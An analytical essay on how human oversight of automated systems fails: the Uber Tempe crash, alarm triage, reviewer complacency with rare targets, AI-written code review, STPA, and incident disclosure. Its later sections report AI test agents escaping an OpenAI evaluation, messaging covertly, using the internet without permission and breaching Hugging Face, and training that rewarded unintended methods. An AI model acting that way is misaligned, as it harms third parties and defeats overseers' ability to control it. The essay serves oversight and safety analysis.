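Uber's self-driving car division had made the opposite choice about what to do while an alarm was in doubt. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

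The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, and did not alert the employee. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before the impact.

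Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms. A car that reacted violently to hazards that weren't there would also have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the employee time to take control. But during that second the car carried on as if the alarm were false, and it didn't alert the employee, who was the only person who could overrule it. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

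Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee was ready to take over the driving while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then gave the cars a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and combined the two jobs. It told the NTSB this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a layer of protection and given more work to the remaining employee, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

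Uber could also check the operators themselves, using a camera in each car that faced the driver's seat. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's reviews of the recordings identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator in the crash. Uber had the recordings it needed to learn that some operators were not watching the road, but it had not assigned enough people to review them.

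The death had causes besides the false-alarm setting. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. By the time the software recognised the emergency, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer have prevented the collision, though braking might have made the impact less severe. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a car still under development, because such a system will raise false alarms. But it objected that Uber had also removed other protections, including the second employee and Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had disabled in case its radar interfered with the test equipment.

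After the crash Uber gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary in 2018, because Uber had also improved the software and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. It had put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. By accepting slower tests and higher staffing costs, the company gave itself better options than false alarms or late braking.

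### What automated triage leaves to decide

People need not check every alarm, because software can examine the alarms first, dismiss those with an innocent explanation and pass on the rest. OpenAI's monitoring already refers possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators before it pages anyone, and the company expects that models will soon do most security work.

Automated triage could greatly reduce the burden. Suppose the company with a million actions a day adds a second program that examines each of the 10,009 alarms. It dismisses 93% of the false ones and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. About 700 false alarms and 8.6 true ones remain, which ten reviewers can handle. The system's detection rate falls from 90% to about 86%, whereas raising the monitor's threshold instead would have cut it to 66%. The second program does better because it examines only about 10,000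 alarms, so the company can use much more computation on each one than it could on each of a million actions.

The second program helps only if it can detect what the first could not. If it merely repeats the monitor's judgement, the company could get the same result for less money by setting a stricter threshold. Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts often relied on knowledge that their tools lacked, such as which changes another department had just made to the network. At one centre, a surge of unusual traffic turned out to come from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. Interviewees valued software that combines and ranks alerts, but six of the 21 complained that it still relied on analysts to filter out the false ones. In the researchers' survey, 18 of 20 practitioners thought that people had to take part in detecting and first assessing possible threats.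 But only two of the 20 used tools based on machine learning, and they had little reason to expect that an AI investigator could read logs and documents as one can in 2026.

Even very good triage leaves managers with much the same decisions. They have to choose how readily the second program dismisses an alarm, which means judging again how much harm a miss would do. They also have to decide how much computing to give it. OpenAI's 20% was an estimate of what its safeguards used in August 2026, and a company could use 5% and dismiss alarms after a quicker look, or use 50%. The company still needs people to answer the remaining alarms, and a rule about whether work continues in the meantime.

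The company also has to decide how to check the triage. In the example, the second program dismisses about 9,300 alarms a day, of which an average of 0.45 are true, or about 1 in 21,000. If one reviewer examined 72 dismissed alarms every day, she would find a mistake about once every 287 working days. In the meantime, she could hardly tell a program that was working as intended from one that dismissed three times as many true alarms. The company would learn more by planting harmful actions of its own and counting how many reach a reviewer, but those tests also take up reviewers' time, so it has to decide how many to run.

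## Do human reviewers deliver what the claim assumes of them?

Once a harmful action reaches a reviewer, she still has to recognise it. In the calculations for the million actions a day, she always does. The staff who wrote the manager's short safety case assumed, more cautiously, that code reviewers recognise 80% of the flaws they examine. That leaves only a little room for error. If the other figures hold, the chance of serious damage stays below 2 in 100 only while reviewers recognise more than two-thirds of the flaws.

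A fixed percentage describes the reliability of a machine part better than that of a person. A reviewer's performance depends on what else she has to do, the results she has already seen from other machines, and how often she expects to find a problem.

### Checking a machine that is usually right

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews decades of research on *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system less closely than one should because it usually works. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They were much worse at noticing the automation's failures if it had been consistently reliable. Volunteers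 who only had to watch the engines noticed the failures easily.

*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. People then miss problems that the machine did not report, or follow its advice when better evidence in front of them contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate the complacency, and training, instructions, and working in a team did not prevent the bias.

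In a control protocol, a reviewer may open a flagged change and find a note from an AI investigator that the change looks harmless. If she simply accepts the note, the company counts the AI's judgement twice, once as the AI's and once as hers. Her check would then not be independent of the machines' checks, although the manager's calculation requires it to be.

People don't always defer to machines. The judges in Utah rejected most recommendations for release, but judges had long made these decisions without a score. A code reviewer whose AI agent has already submitted hundreds of good changes seems closer to the volunteers with the reliable engine monitor.

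### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, somewhat like luggage X-rays. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when half the pictures contained a target to 30% when only 1% did.

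Radiologists show the same pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 specialists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The specialists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

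Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly between professionals and novices. The true average is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed to include them.

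Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Few experiments have used targets as rare as sabotage might be. One exception is a study of records from a game in which players screen airport luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

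### What rarity does to the manager's claim

The manager's reviewers recognised 80% of the flaws in an exercise. If testers planted flaws in half of the changes, the conditions were like those in the radiologists' laboratory session. If the reviewers miss 18 percentage points more in ordinary work, as the radiologists did, they recognise 62% of the flaws they examine. Of 100 sabotaged changes, the monitor flags 90 and the reviewers recognise about 56. The other 44 reach customers, and about 2.2 do serious damage. The claim then fails, even though the reviewers are just as skilled as they were in the exercise.

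The rarity of real alarms is another reason for the company with a million actions a day to use a strict monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real, which is rarer than the targets in nearly all the experiments. At 0.07%, about 1 in 107 is real, close to the rate in the radiologists' clinic. A stricter threshold shortens the queue and makes real alarms about ten times as common among those that reviewers read, which should help reviewers stay willing to believe an alarm.

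This problem gets worse as the agent behaves better, because reviewers learn from experience. If the agent attempts sabotage once in two years, its reviewer will have spent hundreds of working days learning that suspicious changes turn out to be harmless.

Reviewing code differs from searching a picture because the reviewer has to work out what the code does, and a flaw may not be visible in any one place. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, which code reviewers seldom do. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets when real ones become rare. A company therefore has to measure the effect in its own reviewers, since it can't take the size from mammography or even be sure of the direction.

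### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the product, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

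The company got the increase it had asked for. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

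| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Because volume tripled, the percentages understate the growth in unreviewed pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that drew a written comment from a human reviewer also rose, from 39 to about 65. People at the company were reviewing more than before, but the amount of code was growing much faster.

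Yet the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, a rate that He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature.

This is decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers were still doing their job. A steady merge rate means little when approval has become easier, and late in the study the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Developers undo a change only when somebody notices a fault and decides undoing it is the best remedy. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they "cannot rule out quality costs".

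The measures are almost useless for judging whether reviewers catch deliberate sabotage. If 1 change in 100,000 were sabotaged, about two of the 196,212 changes would be, and catching both or neither would make no visible difference to any of these rates.

The growth in silent approvals is also ambiguous. A reviewer may have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add, or the AI tool may already have made her comments. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. So reviewers, who were short of time for all pull requests, don't seem to have approved AI's work with less scrutiny than their colleagues' work.

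*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people accounted for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Some of them were therefore already skipping review before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests.

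*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review. Newcomers' joint work with AI was approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than work from a project's core members, which is the opposite of what should happen if review is supposed to protect a project from people it doesn't know. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code, so people may review AI's work quite thoroughly when they do review it.

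Records like these show who reviewed what, and for how long. Measuring the share of flaws reviewers catch requires planting flaws in their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers.

### When the reviewer is there mainly for show

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements in which a person officially supervises an AI system but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence or the authority to object. A record that this person reviewed a decision then reveals little about whether the organisation could have stopped a bad one. The paper is a perspective piece and presents no new data on how common this is.

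In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and compared the oversight they require with research on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform this oversight, so the policies can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. For example, an agency can answer complaints about an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

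Green's own experiments support part of this. In a 2019 study described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), he and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without a risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in the decisions of the people who were meant to correct the algorithm.

Human review isn't necessarily worthless, since some judges do better than the algorithm. Green's objection is strongest against rules that require a reviewer without specifying how good the reviewer must be. The manager's safety case at least gives a figure that somebody could test and disprove. Google DeepMind's safety case gave none, and the outside reviewers complained in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that its standard of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated". Before an agency adopts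 an algorithm, Green would require it to show that people can provide the oversight it is relying on, and a company could hold itself to the same rule.

Weak oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for people who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest person. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who were used to relying on automation, lost control of the aircraft and received much of the blame.

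The employee in Uber's test car was in a similar position. She was distracted, but Uber had given her two people's work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a reviewer who approves a pull request without comment puts her name to it. If the change later does harm, anyone can look up who approved it, but it is harder to tell from the approval how many other pull requests were waiting for her that day.

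This matters for safety as well as fairness, because a company that blames the reviewer may discipline or retrain her without changing the queue for the next reviewer.

### What improves review

Planted test cases have the best evidence behind them. Airports in many countries already use them. Software adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and immediately notifies the screener if she has spotted it. Airports have mostly used planted threats to train and monitor staff, but they might also make screeners more likely to notice real ones.

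Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students searching for letters. Scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches helped the students find more of the ordinary targets and did not significantly increase false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

If the company with a million actions a day planted test cases in the same proportion, its reviewers would have about 141 more items to check each day, on top of the 707 alarms, and it would need two more reviewers. If recognition rose as much as it did among the students, the reviewers would catch about one more harmful action every two days. Nobody knows whether the result would carry over from letters to code, but testing this would be inexpensive.

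*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) had less encouraging results. It compared two protocols that required the same effort. In one, two people read every image, as an Australian screening service does. In the other, one person read each image, and enough targets were planted that 44% of images contained one. With the planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also seemed to raise more false alarms. They were not convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

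A company worried about sabotage might accept more false alarms. If reviewers are too reluctant to report problems because problems are rare, making them less reluctant is an improvement, provided that missing a problem does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

A more serious limit appeared in another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, in which students looked for two different letters. When all the planted targets were of one letter, the students got no better at finding the other. A company can plant only the kinds of sabotage its testers think of. Its reviewers may get better at finding those kinds but not others, so their measured recognition rate would rise more than their real one.

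Planted cases are still the most direct way to check the manager's 80%. If reviewers found 40 of 50 planted flaws during ordinary work, she could be about 95% confident that they find more than the two-thirds her claim needs. Finding 16 of 20 is also 80%, but that sample is too small to give her the same confidence. The testers would have to plant the flaws slowly, as Evans and colleagues did, unless the company planned to keep up a faster rate permanently.

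Kasneci and Kasneci recommend measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect, how long they spend on each case, and how often they override the system or escalate a concern. Override rates alone are hard to interpret because, as they point out, reviewers who approve nearly everything may be supervising a very good model or approving cases without really checking them. Setting a target for overrides would also lead to some unnecessary ones. Planted errors help show whether reviewers are really checking, because the company knows which cases they should have rejected.

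They also recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions. Reviewers need time to read what they review, but extra time may not be enough. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a picture they have not looked at. A minimum budget may do more to discipline managers than reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, it would have forced managers to hire more reviewers or merge less code.

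Evidence is divided on whether adding a second reviewer helps. Some experiments found that a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity, while others found that when one person misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

Parasuraman and Manzey read the evidence as showing that ordinary training does little to reduce automation bias. Training in which people see the automation fail looks more useful. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, people trained this way checked the automation more carefully afterwards, though some complacency remained. A company could show new reviewers real cases in which its monitor cleared something harmful.

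The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering. Moving people between tasks might help them concentrate, but the study compared rare targets with common ones and did not test work schedules. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to detect when an individual's performance drops and she needs a break.

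Rewards can help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for finding different targets were unequal. Many software companies instead reward letting changes through. Where they measure success by merged pull requests, a reviewer who holds up a change lowers a colleague's score.

Kasneci and Kasneci want companies to define in advance which failures will halt a release, and to give reviewers a recognised way to escalate concerns. The evidence for giving reviewers such authority comes more from incidents than from experiments. At Target, for example, nobody acted on a correct alarm. A company could also test this authority by planting a flaw shortly before an important deadline and seeing whether the reviewer who finds it can delay the release.

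## How can the organisation itself be put inside the analysis?

A code reviewer who finds a flaw just before a deadline can delay the release only if she has the authority to do so and her manager respects it. The manager's safety case for the coding agent also contains premises about how the company will behave, such as that it stops using the agent after the first sabotage it finds. The manager's staff listed reasons to doubt these premises, but they had no systematic way to work out who might make them false, or why. Safety engineers have a method for this, which grew out of a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2004.

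### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that begins with a broken part or a human mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that this explanation fits modern accidents less and less well, because a complex system can do harm even when every part works as designed.

One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did that. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The flow of water stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents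 escaped into the air.

A more reliable computer would have done the same thing. The designers needed a rule about how the parts worked together, that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve. Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole plant. An engineer can test a valve on its own to learn how reliably it meets its specification, but not whether it is safe.

A control protocol can also fail because of how people interact. Suppose a monitor sends its alarms to a company's security team, whose job is to look for intruders. The team finds that no outsider has broken in and closes the alarm. The researchers who would have recognised a misbehaving model never see the alarm, so the model continues to misbehave even though the monitor and both teams have done their jobs.

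Leveson also objects that investigators can stop tracing a chain of events wherever they like. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. An investigator could say that the captain skipped the usual check with the other pilot. She could also say that the airline had not warned its crews about duplicate names, that the printed chart and the computer used different labels for Rozo, or that no worldwide standard covered such databases. Any one of these would explain the mistake, and an investigator who mainly wants to assign blame will probably stop at the captain.

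The causes may also go back years. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary had switched off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Eventually almost any slip could have set off a disaster, though nobody had decided to make the plant dangerous. Leveson thinks this kind of drift is predictable, because people under pressure to save money keep looking for precautions they can do without. The software company that doubled its output may have been drifting too, as people reviewed a shrinking share of its changes.

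### Who directs whom

Leveson looks for such problems in advance by drawing a diagram of who directs whom. Legislatures are at the top. Below them are regulators, industry associations, insurers, unions and courts, then the company's senior management, its project or operations managers, the staff at the controls, the automated controllers, and the physical process. Instructions pass down from each level to the next, and information about how well they worked should pass back up. The diagram has one hierarchy for developing a product and another for operating it. The two are connected because a manufacturer must tell operators what conditions it assumed, and operators must report what happens in use.

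At the company with the coding agent, executives set the manager's budget and deadlines. The manager decides how many code reviewers to employ and how suspicious a change must look before the monitor flags it. The reviewers approve or reject changes. They should tell the manager how long their queue is and what they have found, and she should tell the executives how much of the agent's work nobody has checked.

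Leveson uses "control" more broadly than AI control researchers, who apply it to the model. For her, it means direction and feedback at every level, so a regulator controls a company and a budget controls a reviewer. A manager controls some people and is controlled by others. In Leveson's diagram, the size of the audit budget is an instruction from management, and like any other instruction, it can be unsafe.

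Anyone who controls something needs a goal, a way to act, an understanding of how the thing works and a way to find out its state. The executive who told his developers to double their output had a goal and the authority to act. But he measured merged pull requests, so he could see how much code they produced but not how many flaws their reviewers missed.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) turn the theory into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the diagram, look for instructions that could be unsafe, and work out why somebody might give such an instruction or why a sound one might not be carried out. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as when someone must decide without the necessary information or has the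 information but no power to act on it.

They also offer a practical rule for drawing the system boundary, which is to include whatever the system's designers have some control over. By that rule, RobotCorp's safety case should have included the corporate functions it left out, because although RobotCorp can't control the internet or the law, it can control how many reviewers it hires.

### Four ways a pause can go wrong

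Leveson and Thomas list four ways an instruction can be unsafe and say these are provably the only ones. Suppose the manager can pause the coding agent's work.

| How the instruction is unsafe | What the manager might do |
|---|---|
| She does not give it when it is needed | She lets the agent carry on after an alarm suggests that it is planting flaws |
| She gives it when it does harm | She stops the agent halfway through an urgent security repair, which leaves customers exposed |
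| She gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | She pauses the agent after its flawed change has reached customers, or switches off the monitor before she has stopped the agent |
| She ends it too soon or too late | She restarts the agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved, or keeps it off so long that engineers turn to another agent that nobody monitors |

Pausing a system can be dangerous. The accident at the English reactor happened because the computer left every control as it was, which is much like pausing. A company that plans to stop its agents in an emergency needs to know which of their tasks are dangerous to leave half done.

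The analysts then ask what could lead a sensible manager to make each mistake. She might fail to pause the agent because the alarm went to somebody else, because she took the sabotage for an honest mistake, or because she thought only her director could approve a delay. She might restart it too soon because nobody told her about an earlier incident. Each answer suggests a rule, such as requiring whoever ends a pause to see every earlier report about the same agent first.

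A correct instruction may also have no effect. Leveson describes major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators ordered a valve to move and their instruments indicated that it had. The instruments showed only that the valve had received power. A screen that reads "paused" because someone pressed the button would have the same weakness. The manager needs evidence that the agent has stopped.

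Leveson and Thomas emphasise that a line of control on the diagram does not mean that the controlled party will obey. Analysts therefore have to consider what happens if an agent, or a team with a deadline, ignores an instruction to pause.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alarms mainly protects against pausing too late or not at all. It does not specify when work can safely resume, a question that mattered in the incident that led to the rule.

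### What people at OpenAI knew before July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyber-attacks. The agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion was at its worst between 11 and 13 July. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before then, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

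| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of the response in July did not know about the messages or what they meant |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents' messages | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
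| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after agents had overloaded an internal service | The team repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | Another alarm led investigators to the agents | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

In Leveson's terms, staff didn't order a pause in June when one was needed, and testing restarted too soon in July. OpenAI stopped the tests six days after the worst of the attack was over.

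These decisions may have seemed more reasonable at the time than they do in hindsight. The tests required models to attack software, so an alarm about suspicious activity may not have surprised the on-call staff. In July the security team needed to repair an overloaded service, and did so. Leveson argues that most such decisions are sensible given what people know and what their employer is asking of them. It is more useful to ask why someone had known about the messages for over five weeks without the people who needed to know finding out.

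IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the breach to how OpenAI handled such warnings. That seems right but incomplete, because the responders were on a lower level of the ladder. People above them decided what on-call staff should be told and what those staff had to establish before letting a test continue. IANS's own experts thought the published account left open broader questions about standards, controls and governance.

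Three questions help to find those people: who decided what was monitored, who ran the test environment, and who had to be told?

OpenAI decided what to monitor and left some runs unmonitored. It also gave the models in these tests fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Emily Forlini, 2026) reports that the monitoring alerted the on-call staff in June but did not alert the researchers running the test. A company can therefore have a working monitor whose alerts don't reach the people who best understand the test.

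OpenAI also ran the test environment, so it had the authority to stop the test. Hugging Face's systems were at risk, but it had no such authority and did not know the test existed.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It then notified Hugging Face, and on 21 July it publicly disclosed its part. Companies that test models on cyber-attacks could check their own tests whenever they hear of an unexplained attack elsewhere.

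OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. That period covers most of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but leaves out the observation in May, the decision in June, the response on 5 July and the week before OpenAI found out. The two groups therefore studied the agents' behaviour closely, while OpenAI itself examined most of its staff's decisions. In late August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the working practices behind its response.

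The agents' behaviour also had causes on the development side of Leveson's diagram. Axios reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods their designers never intended. Better alarms would not have corrected the training, because the people who design it also need to hear about such behaviour.

### When another organisation runs the test

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's case involved misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July, up to about three months after the earliest of those tests. Google has also disclosed a misconfigured outside evaluation.

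When an outside organisation runs a test, the developer knows the model and the tester knows the test environment. Each may assume that the other has checked whether the model can reach real systems. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process and neither directs the other, each can leave a responsibility to the other. The arrangement also has an advantage, because either organisation can stop a test without waiting for the other.

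The three questions are therefore harder to answer for a shared test than for one that OpenAI runs on its own computers. The developer might monitor the model's reasoning while the tester monitors the network, so neither would see everything. If the tester notices something odd, it needs to know whom to call at the developer and whether it can stop the test first and explain later. A contract could settle this and also require the tester to show, before each test, that the model cannot reach anything outside the test environment, as a manufacturer has to tell its customers what conditions its safety analysis assumed.

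The organisation whose systems a model enters has no part in such a contract, so someone else has to be responsible for telling it.

### Who had to be told

OpenAI was slow to learn about the Hugging Face breach but disclosed it quickly. In another case, which involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the Australian government heard about the incident weeks after OpenAI did. Better monitoring would help a company learn of incidents sooner, but it would not prevent a delay like the one in the Medicare case, where the company already has the information and has to decide to pass it on.

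A late warning is unsafe in much the same way as a late pause. The people who run a portal are the ones who can search its records for damage, close a weakness and warn its users, but they can't start until they know about the problem. The developer may want to finish its investigation before it says anything. A deadline for a first, incomplete warning would take that choice away from people who have reasons to wait.

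State law may not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who thought the breach seemingly would not count as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. Only California's law was in force at the time. In Europe, reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

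California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. The reports go privately to a state office, where a single science adviser reviews them. According to Transformer, an adviser who found something alarming could do no more than write to the state's attorney general. This is close to the flaw that Leveson and Thomas expect a diagram to expose, in which information reaches someone who cannot act on it.

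After the event, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. Officials can use such demands to find out what went wrong, but not in time to stop the test.

### Incentives, haste and ritual

A diagram shows who could have stopped a test but not why they might prefer to let it run. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs argue from past disasters that people often knew about the hazards beforehand but that their organisations had given them reasons not to act.

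Incentives can lead a company to treat safety work as a cost. Under business pressure, Boeing played down the risks of a new subsystem in its 737 MAX. It told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence of safety, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. The fatal crashes that followed grounded the fleet for more than a year.

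Organisations that are always in a hurry tend to make up time by cutting safety margins. During the Cold War, the US Navy left safety-critical work out of the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, and later lost the submarine. Kroll and colleagues see the same haste in AI companies that believe they are in a race.

The person who discovers bad news may also not pass it on. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in a test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

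An organisation may also follow safety procedures without becoming any safer. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for paperwork that nobody uses to make decisions. They also doubt that appointing an official critic helps, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when the group knows the role is a formality. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, several engineers warned repeatedly that the weather was too cold, but they could not stop the launch.

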